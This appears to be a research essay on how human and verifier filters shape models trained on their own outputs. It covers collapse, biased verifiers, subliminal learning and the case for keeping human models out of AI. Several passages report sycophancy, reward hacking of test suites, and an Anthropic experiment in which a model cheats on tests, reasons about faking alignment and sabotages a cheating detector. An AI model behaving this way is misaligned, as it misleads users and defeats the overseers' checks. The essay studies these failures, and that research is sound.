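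The judge probably needs to assess the output without talking to the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts people had written about their own conduct. When replying to the posters, the models tended to soften or withhold criticisms they had made when evaluating the same posts independently. A company could use such independent evaluations to check replies that users liked, though the study didn't train a model this way.

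### Users who stop accepting

The GPT-4o episode partly supports Cursor's argument that real users catch reward hacking. Public complaints came quickly, and OpenAI says early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by the Sunday after the release. In Naveed and Fain's ratings, people did not rate the two deliberately agreeable versions significantly higher than the one without instructions, which also suggests that flattery has limits.

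But that version was already quite agreeable, and people still preferred it to the more accurate one. In the policy discussions, 13.9% of conversations with the objective version left people less confident in their opinions, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions. Becoming less confident can be useful, but people may not feel well served by it.

Users can correct only the failures they notice. A programmer will see that an edit has broken the build, and many ChatGPT users recognized absurd praise. But someone who receives a false booking confirmation won't know until later, and someone whose mistaken belief the model has confirmed may never find out. When a model treats only 2% of users badly, those users are giving it a thumbs-up and the other 98% see nothing to complain about.

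## What does each filter do to a model over many rounds?

A filter that slightly favours one kind of output may have little effect in a single round, but the effect compounds because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. We can calculate this with simple arithmetic if we assume that training works perfectly, so that after each round the generator produces every output exactly as often as it appeared in the kept set. Real training is less exact.

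### The two update rules

Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces output y, and A the share of its outputs that pass. With a perfect verifier, each round is plain rejection sampling:

p_new(y) = p(y) / A if y passes, and 0 if it fails

This leaves the odds between two correct outputs unchanged. In the second round every output passes, so A equals 1 and the update doesn't change the model.

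For a human filter, suppose that a person picks one of K candidates according to Jeon and colleagues' formula for noisy choices with β set to 1. The probability of picking a candidate is then proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. On average, K·p(y) of the candidates are copies of y. If K is large, the values of e^r for all the candidates add up to about K·Z, where Z is the average of e^r over the generator's outputs. The person therefore picks any one copy of y with probability e^r(y) / (K·Z). Multiplying this by the number of copies gives

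p_new(y) = p(y) · e^r(y) / Z

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the original probability of y has been multiplied by e^(t·r(y)) and by a factor that is the same for all outputs. Between any two outputs, the odds shift towards the one with the higher reward in every round.

The verifier's rule is a special case of this one, in which every passing output has a reward of 0 and every failing output a reward of minus infinity. Then e^r is 1 for passing outputs and 0 for failing ones, and Z is the pass rate.

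### Three answers to one task

Suppose a model gives three answers to a task. A and B are correct, and C is wrong but persuasive. The model starts by giving A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. People like B best, perhaps because it is clearer. They give A a reward of 0, B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0.5.

| Rounds | Verifier: A, B, C | Human choice: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
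| 1 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 41%, 37%, 22% |
| 2 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 23%, 56%, 21% |
| 3 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 11%, 73%, 16% |
| 5 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2%, 91%, 7% |

The verifier removes C immediately, but the model keeps giving A three times as often as B, no matter how many rounds it trains. Human choice makes B the usual answer within a few rounds. It also makes C slightly more common at first, and from the third round on, the model gives the wrong answer C more often than the correct answer A.

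C's share eventually shrinks only because people like B more. If C's reward were 1.2, C would have 73% after five rounds and B would have 27%.

The human figures assume that people choose among very many candidates. Smaller sets slow the process, because picking one of K candidates can make an output at most K times as common in one round. With two candidates, B reaches 27% after the first round instead of 37%.

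### Where a verifier's later gains come from

The verifier's rule predicts no progress after the first round, yet OProver and other systems improved over several rounds. The rule treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one task can improve its work on another. A prover that never solved a problem in the first round may solve it in 2% of attempts in the second. Those proofs then join the kept set and may help the prover solve harder problems in the third.

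New tasks can also keep the loop going. In each round, the method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates a large pool of candidate tasks and selects those that target the model's current weaknesses. A strong labeller supplies verified answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data collected so far.

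In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that a model can improve by training on outputs it has filtered itself if the inputs are new. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles and keep the summaries to which it gave the highest probability. Training on these summaries improved the model, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the new information in the additional articles. On a mathematical task with no new inputs, a model could not improve by choosing among its own answers, because it often ranked a worse answer above a good one. When it wrote 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was accurate to within 1% on 60.4% of problems, but the one it ranked highest was that accurate on only 19.2%.

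### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of accuracy or variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. A perfect verifier protects against the loss of accuracy but not the loss of variety.

The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that indiscriminate training on generated data makes rare events disappear and narrows a model's behaviour. It also describes a theoretical result in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), however, describes the literature as split, because models that accumulate real data alongside synthetic data can avoid collapse.

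Chance alone can remove variety. Suppose a particular correct output makes up 1% of the outputs that pass the filter, and the kept set has 100 outputs. The probability that it doesn't appear in the kept set is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained to match the kept set exactly would then never produce it again. A verifier can't bring it back, because it only checks what the generator writes. Larger kept sets make such losses rarer.

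Without a filter, accuracy can also fall. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples of computing eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They trained a new model on 10 million of its unfiltered answers, and the new model did worse than the original. When they kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

### Human choice as preference optimization

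The rule for human choice comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is the image generators described earlier, which produce four pictures at a time. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, so training on it means training on those users' choices.

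Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with many candidates, t rounds of this loop have the same effect as a standard form of RLHF, which maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The solution to that problem multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), so t rounds correspond to β = 1/t, and five rounds to β = 0.2. The loop does this without a reward model or the rejected pictures. A company that trains on the pictures users enlarged is therefore optimizing for their preferences, even if it only meant to collect good pictures.

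Under a human filter, the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises as long as the model's outputs differ in reward. In the long run, all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original odds relative to one another, as correct outputs do under a verifier. These theorems assume that the model learns the kept set exactly and that people's preferences never change.

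Mixing in real data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every training set includes some real data, the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data. The model also stays within a fixed distance of the real data if human-chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set. With four pictures per choice (K = 4), the limit is 25%. If human-chosen outputs make up 10%, no picture can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the real data.

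In the three-answer example, if half of every training set keeps the original mix of 60%, 20% and 20% and the filter picks the other half from many candidates, the shares settle at about 41%, 40% and 18%. A survives, but so does C, because the original mix contains both. AlphaProof's 10% share of human proof steps may steady its loop in a similar way, with the advantage that Lean has checked those steps.

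Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier in place of people in their experiments. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, made 50,000 images per round, and a simulated choice kept 2,500 of them.

- When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds.
- When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked, the classes became more and more unequal, although the reward favoured no class by name. The classifier was simply more confident about some classes than others.
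- When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

The second result shows a risk in loops with human filters, since a preference that seems unrelated to subject matter can still change what a model produces. It also matters whose preferences the loop amplifies. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the raters for one widely used image dataset were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

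### When people disagree

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem assumes that everyone has the same rewards. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which each choice comes from one of two groups with different favourites. They prove that if the groups' tastes differ enough, the model settles on a mixture of both favourites, roughly in proportion to how often each group chooses.

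For example, suppose the choices come from the raters described earlier, 60% of whom prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. If each group rates its favourite 3 points above the other group's, Falahati and colleagues' bounds put the final share of short answers between 58% and 63%. With a difference of 1 point, the bounds are 37% and 95%. With a difference of half a point, the bounds no longer rule out one style disappearing.

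Letting individuals choose can therefore preserve a minority taste that best-of-N selection with a single learned judge would eliminate. But the theorem also assumes that no other output appeals enough to both groups to spread. In the 3-point example, if each group gives the other's favourite 0 points, a compromise answer that both groups rate above about 2.4 would spread through the model's outputs, which might be a good outcome but would not be the mixture the theorem describes.

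### When some choices are hostile

Some people may deliberately pick bad outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to pick unpopular outputs on a competitor's platform. They prove that the competitor's model still moves towards what real users like if the hostile users' rewards are positively correlated with the real users' rewards. If the correlation is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, and the model may move away from what real users like.

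The experiments again used CIFAR-10, with simulated users who preferred some classes to others. When 20% of the preference labels were flipped at random, the generator still made a reasonable share of the favourite classes, although the results varied considerably between runs. When an algorithm chose which 20% to flip, the generator produced mostly the least popular classes, so the damage depended on which labels were flipped.

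Real data helped less here than in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. Adding real images moved the generator towards the mix of classes in those images, but not towards what users preferred.

Under Wei and Zhang's formula, sincere users who reward persuasive errors would have the same effect as malicious users if what persuades them is negatively correlated with what they would choose when better informed.

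### When preferences shift

Using a model can also change what people like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the model's typical output after every round. The paper proves that if the model trains only on what users pick, the process can end at any single output, with the model producing nothing else and people's tastes adapted to it. It ends at a particular output if that output has a large enough initial advantage.

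In the earlier example, B wins from any starting point that includes it. But if tastes follow exposure, A could win because people saw it most often at the beginning. People would then be satisfied with A, but their satisfaction would be poor evidence that they had wanted A.

Wei, Xie and colleagues also prove that with enough real data in every round, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts. With the settings in their main experiments, the theorem's condition would allow only about one user-chosen output per ten billion training examples. They note that the theorem's constants are worst cases and that much larger shares can work in practice.

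In one set of experiments, simulated users chose among images for 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images, the ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

These experiments are better evidence for lock-in than for shifting preferences. The simulated users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most about 18% over 20 rounds. Fixed preferences would probably have led to much the same result, as they did in Ferbach and colleagues' aeroplane experiment. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's opinions, so real preferences can shift, but it is unclear how quickly they would in a training loop.

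### How accurate a verifier has to be

The verifier in the example with three answers never makes a mistake. Feng and colleagues asked how many mistakes a loop can tolerate. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the probability that the filter keeps a right answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. They define a breakdown point

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and prove that a model trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p* and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. In other words, the model succeeds if the kept set contains more right answers than wrong ones. Without a filter, p* is one half. A filter that keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a p* of two-thirds, so it can cope with a generator that is wrong 60% of the time.

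This theorem is about a simple model that sorts items into two classes and has unlimited training data, so the errors average out. They don't average out for a language model that learns to reproduce its training data, so if 40% of the kept answers are wrong, about 40% of its new answers will be too.

Repeated rounds can make up for this if the filter's mistakes are random, because each round multiplies the ratio of wrong answers to right ones by ψ/φ. If the verifier in the earlier example accepts C half the time, C falls from 20% to 11% after one round and to under 1% after five. But if the verifier always accepts C, as a test suite with a gap would, C stays at 20% no matter how many rounds follow.

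Feng and colleagues' experiments broadly supported the theory. On the eigenvalue task, filters with a higher p* produced better models, and the new model began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65. On the news summarization task, Llama 3 was a poor filter for Llama 2's summaries, even though it wrote better ones itself. Training on the summaries it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection.

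### Where a biased verifier leads

A filter can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies this in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The verifier uses its own estimate of the line and rejects data points too far from it.

Suppose flats in a city sell for €5,000 per square metre. A model fitted to a handful of sales estimates €3,000, and the verifier's estimate is €6,000. In each round, the model generates imaginary sales based on its estimate, the verifier discards those it rates implausible, and the model fits a new line to the rest. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimate rises to €3,600, then €4,080, and is almost exactly right after five rounds, at about €5,020. After ten rounds it is about €5,680, and it continues towards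 €6,000.

Yi and colleagues prove that one round of a verifier-filtered loop improves the model if the verifier removes more random error than its bias adds. They also prove that over many rounds, with enough generated data, the model converges to the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is true. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change the belief it converges to.

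The rule that a second round with a verifier does nothing doesn't apply here, because a regression model always scatters its outputs around its current line. In every round, some outputs fail, so the filter keeps pulling the line towards the one it is centred on. Language models also still produce failures after training, so a biased verifier could probably pull them in a similar way, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

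Experiments with other kinds of model showed early gains that levelled off. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a filter scored as most realistic. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images became much worse.

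The filter in this experiment was a judge trained on those 60,000 images, so the loop passed on information the judge already had. Judges trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse. *Grounded Scaling* similarly argues that verification changes where a model collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse, because the model drifts towards whatever the verifier scores highest. An advantage is that engineers can measure how inaccurate the verifier is on difficult test cases.

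### Errors that a verifier always accepts

Random mistakes are easier to correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifier's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as random noise. If engineers can estimate the error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that, on average, training moves in the same direction as it would with correct rewards. The paper tested two versions of this correction, and both improved models' reasoning.

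Gaps in a specification are different, because the verifier accepts the same wrong outputs every time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect by training a 4-billion-parameter model on verifiers that accepted too much, while an exact verifier scored every output without influencing the training. In every repetition, the model trained with the first verifier got a lower true reward than one trained on exact rewards, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second verifier, which accepted too much for a different reason, did even more damage.

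Under the idealized update rule, the odds between these accepted errors and correct outputs would never change. Reinforcement learning can change them. If a model has a separate adjustable score for each output and trains with REINFORCE, the odds favoring the more common of two accepted outputs keep growing as long as some outputs still fail. An accepted wrong output that starts out more common than the correct one therefore becomes even more common relative to it.

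In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when accepted errors take over in models whose outputs share parameters. They identify two forces. The first arises because accepted errors earn rewards, which pushes training towards more errors, and it grows with the errors' share of accepted outputs. The second depends on how accepted outputs differ from rejected ones. Suppose short programs pass a test suite more often than long ones, and the shortest programs just print the expected results. Training the model away from failures then also moves it towards cheating. In other cases, the second force can instead reduce the share of errors.

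The verifier's score can rise while the model gets worse. For example, suppose 50% of outputs pass at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all outputs are correct. Later, 80% pass but half of those are wrong, so only 40% of all outputs are correct. Moya and colleagues prove the exact conditions under which this happens in an idealized form of training with no random noise. The conditions can change as the model learns, so growing errors may later stop growing.

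They also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, even if it contains every prompt, output and reward, because the record would look the same if all the accepted outputs were correct. They propose auditing some accepted outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the trend. An audit requires a source of judgement other than the verifier, such as a person or a more complete set of tests.

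## Does filtering by a verifier keep a system ignorant of people?

An audit by a person is only useful if the system hasn't learned how to satisfy that person. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed building AI systems that know as little as possible about people. Training on a verifier's decisions can help, since a proof checker's decisions, for example, add nothing about anyone's purposes, but a system can still learn about people through the other two channels described earlier, the task and what the generator already knows.

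### The case for avoiding human models

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By a human model they mean any part of an AI system that represents people's preferences, thinking or behaviour, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the ways of finding out, such as asking people whether something looks good. Human models capture the results of those methods, and a system that optimizes hard for those results may diverge from what people would want on reflection.

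Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and planners check its designs on made-up cities before using one. If the system has information about transit but not about planners, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has information about what planners approve of, the design may look good only because it suits their way of checking. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the student's marks a poorer guide to what the student knows.

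For example, suppose 20% of a system's designs are good and the planners approve 80% of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad designs, two-thirds of the approved designs are good. If the system can predict the planners well enough to get 60% of its bad designs approved, only a quarter of the approved designs are good.

Avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem. When an audit finds a flawed design, the developers change the system and try again, and after many corrections they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it much less worrying than training directly on approval, which applies the same pressure far more often.

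Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A system that pursues the wrong goal by mistake is probably less dangerous if the goal concerns puzzles than if it concerns human preferences, because a single wrong sign could turn "satisfy people" into its opposite. A good model of human psychology also makes it easier for a system to manipulate people or hide things from them. A detailed simulation of a person might deserve moral consideration, and modelling people, who pursue goals, could produce parts of the system that pursue their own goals. They think this last effect is small, and they don't regard their arguments as decisive.

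Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a plan called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't processing anything else. Without detailed knowledge of human behaviour, the model would be much less able to deceive people.

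Hubinger thinks the most capable models of this kind would probably still develop goals that conflict with people's, and a model that considers only its own problems could create another model that considers more. Developers would therefore also have to stop the model from running goal-seeking processes of its own, or keep those processes focused on the immediate task.

Both proposals require more than a verifier. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people.

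David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also want less human judgement in training, but their concern is capability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI agents should learn from the results of their actions instead of from "human prejudgement", a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. In their view, raters who don't recognize a good new idea will mark it down. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't show how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

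Silver and Sutton don't want agents to be ignorant of people. In one of their examples, a person gives feedback after eating a cake by reporting whether it tasted good. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, argues that making such agents care about human welfare is not straightforward.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept from human text

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero, starting from a language model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped the usual next step of training on example answers. Instead, the model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and programs checked its answers. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used no learned judge for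 these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's reasoning still showed clear signs of human text. During training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step, and one solution contained the phrase "aha moment". It sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which DeepSeek thinks may be because the pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not encourage or discourage any of these habits.

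DeepSeek also credits pretraining for much of R1-Zero's success. The web pages and books contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then make the good ones more likely. Some pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from systems that human raters helped train.

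DeepSeek then built R1, the version for general use, from the same base model. Its training added conversational examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
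| ArenaHard | Answering difficult user requests, with GPT-4 as judge | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was about as good as R1 at mathematics and science but much worse at giving people what they asked for. But the base model probably already had most of the knowledge of people that this requires. An early version of R1 scored 71.7 on IF-Eval and 77.0 on ArenaHard after learning from thousands of conversational examples, and a model that knew little about people could hardly have learned so much from so few. Training for correctness didn't reward R1-Zero for using this knowledge.

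To close this route, developers would have to start from a model that had never seen human text. At first such a model would write almost no correct solutions, so the loop would have almost nothing to train on. Developers could partly close it by pretraining only on mathematics and code, much as AlphaProof's developers did, but the model would be much worse at understanding ordinary requests. Word problems and code comments would also still contain information about the people who wrote them.

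### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero practised on problems that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this human contribution by having a model invent its own problems. The model writes short programs and then attempts three kinds of task:

- predicting a program's output from its input
- finding an input that produces a given output
- writing a program that fits a description and some examples of inputs and outputs

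Python runs the programs and supplies the correct results. The model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. For inventing a task, it earns 1 minus its own success rate on that task, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A task it solves in two of eight attempts, for example, earns 0.75. This favours tasks that are hard but not impossible, much as AlphaProof's scheduler does. The only example Zhao and colleagues gave was a program that returns its input unchanged.

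A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model in the study averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems.

The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to this stage of training. The loop started from pretrained models, and how much they gained depended on the model. It added 10.2 points to the Qwen coding model above but only 3.2 to Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size. One of the invented programs calculated a triangle's area with Heron's formula, which the model presumably learned from human text.

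The Llama version also produced some disturbing reasoning, including a statement that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The sentence may only echo science fiction from the pretraining data, and it is not evidence of a plan. But the model described people as opponents to outwit even though the loop had only used rewards based on Python's results.

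Training on invented tasks removes much of the information about people that human-written tasks contain, but it also means the model practises on problems nobody asked it to solve. That is acceptable for training general reasoning. A company that wants a better booking system, however, must at some point describe what it wants.

### Chess engines and human moves

Chess allows a cleaner test, because a program can learn the game without human text. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compares two strong engines with a system called Maia. Stockfish searches ahead and evaluates positions by rules that human experts developed. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. Maia uses a neural network like Leela's, but it learned to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, a free chess website. It has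 nine versions, each trained on games between players of similar strength.

The researchers measured how often each system chose the move a human player had made. They used about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. They left out the opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

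No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of the human moves. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version of Maia for players rated 1100 matched more than 50% of their moves, compared with about 35% for Stockfish. The gap was smaller among stronger players, who more often find the best move, but Maia was still ahead by about 5 percentage points.

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing at random would match a person's move about 3% of the time. The engines did far better mostly because people and engines both look for good moves. Leela also matched people more often than versions of Stockfish with limited search, even though Leela learned from no human games and human experts developed Stockfish's rules. Resembling people is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned about them.

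The engines lacked knowledge of how particular people play. Leela was about equally accurate at predicting the moves of weak and strong players. Limiting how far Stockfish searched did not make it play more like a weak player, and its strongest versions were generally best at predicting players of almost every level. Each Maia was best at predicting players close to the level it had learned from. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake, which could help a coach teach a student or help an opponent set traps. Kumar and Garrabrant would like to keep this kind of knowledge out of powerful AI systems.

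Human text can give a model some knowledge of people even when nobody intends it. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reliably produces humanlike moves when it reads a game in standard notation, although OpenAI isn't known to have trained it for chess. For comparison, the model in *Maia-2* (2024), which was built to predict human moves, learned from 169 million games.

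Chess engines don't need human data because the rules define every legal move and every win. Few useful tasks have rules this complete, so requiring AI systems to be equally ignorant of people would rule out most of what people want AI to do. Formal mathematics comes close to having such rules. Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo, a system in which one agent proposes conjectures and another proves them. But such a system would have no information about which conjectures mathematicians care about.

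### Traits that survive filtering

A verifier can also fail to remove traits that the generator already has. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to the preference.

In the experiment, a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the teacher's instructions. Afterwards, the student is more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. The program is a verifier that works perfectly, but the student still picks up the teacher's preference.

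Cloud and colleagues found that this generally works only if the teacher and student share a base model. They also proved that, in an idealized case where both start with the same parameters, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Self-improvement loops normally meet this condition, because the generator trains on its own outputs or those of its previous version. If the new version continues from the old one, it already has the same traits, so training on those outputs adds little. The effect could matter more if engineers go back to the original base model and train it on verified outputs from a later version, hoping to keep the skills and lose any bad habits, because the outputs might bring back some of those habits.

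Later research suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied how it depends on the training method. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model, in which engineers leave the original weights W₀ unchanged and train a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their rank, which determines how much the addition can represent, and α sets the addition's strength. In one experiment, the teacher had instructions to love wolves, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves.

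| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the test left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. Much of the effect in these tests came from how the added weights processed a single word in those instructions, "Qwen". Preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all, and neither did preferences in Llama 3.1.

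Subliminal learning is therefore a weak reason to expect knowledge of people to spread through a large loop that trains all of a model's parameters. But Nief and colleagues tested only small models, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. A detailed understanding of people is also very different from a favourite animal, and these experiments don't show whether it could transfer the same way.

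The ways to block the effect have drawbacks for a self-improvement loop. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues eliminated it by skipping the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed. In a loop that trains an older model on a newer one's outputs, these tokens probably include much of what the older model needs to learn. Engineers could instead use outputs from a model with a different base, but then the system would no longer be learning from its own work.

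### What developers choose

People also influence a verifier-filtered loop by choosing the problems, changing the settings when something looks wrong, and deciding when to stop training and which saved version to release.

After seeing R1 mix languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek's developers added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. They also found that training for too long on scores from learned judges could lead to reward hacking, so they used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

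In Absolute Zero, the model invents its own tasks, but the developers chose the kinds of task. The paper justifies this choice by comparing versions of the system on benchmarks written by people. A version that used only the first kind of task averaged 43.3, compared with 46.8 for the full system.

Choices between versions carry little information. Suppose developers save a copy of the model every 400 steps during a run of 10,400 steps and release the one that reviewers like best. A choice among 26 copies conveys at most log₂26, or about 4.7, bits. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that outer-loop pressure is weaker than training on approval, where each of millions of outputs can add information. But a few bits can still matter, because if one copy has learned to write convincing explanations for wrong answers, reviewers may choose it for that reason.

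The choice of problems can convey much more about people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and that a transit system for people is hard to specify without describing people.

To close this route completely, developers would have to choose every problem and setting in advance and release whatever the training produced. They could not react to mixed languages or an "uh-oh moment", so the system might be more ignorant of people but also less safe. As a compromise, they could reserve some auditors to only approve or reject the final system, without giving the developers any comments. If the auditors rejected it, the developers would have to fix it without knowing what the auditors had found.

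### When cheating on tests spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment suggesting that training for correctness can affect much more than how a system solves problems. If so, limiting what the system learns about people matters more than it would otherwise.

The team gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

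The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At the same point in training, its scores on all the team's measures of other misbehaviour also rose sharply. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in 50% of its answers about pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The training had rewarded neither behaviour.

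According to the team, the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. A model that learns to cheat may therefore come to act like the kind of character who cheats. A chess engine trained by playing itself could exploit a fault in its scoring program, but it has no concept of cheating to link to other bad behaviour. Pretraining and the verifier together therefore caused a problem that neither would probably have caused alone.

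Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly helped. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks with tools. Three remedies worked:

- **Preventing the cheating.** If the model never learned to cheat, the other misbehaviour didn't appear. This requires finding the loopholes first, which is hard in large collections of coding tasks.
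- **More varied safety training.** Adding situations beyond ordinary chat reduced the misbehaviour in longer tasks. This brings more human judgement into the training.
- **Telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting.** The team calls this inoculation prompting. It reduced the misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

Inoculation takes almost no effort, but the model still cheats, so its code is still unreliable. Inoculation also depends on the model's understanding of people, because permission can change the meaning of an action only for a system that has some idea of rules and of breaking them. Removing human knowledge would therefore remove this remedy along with the problem.

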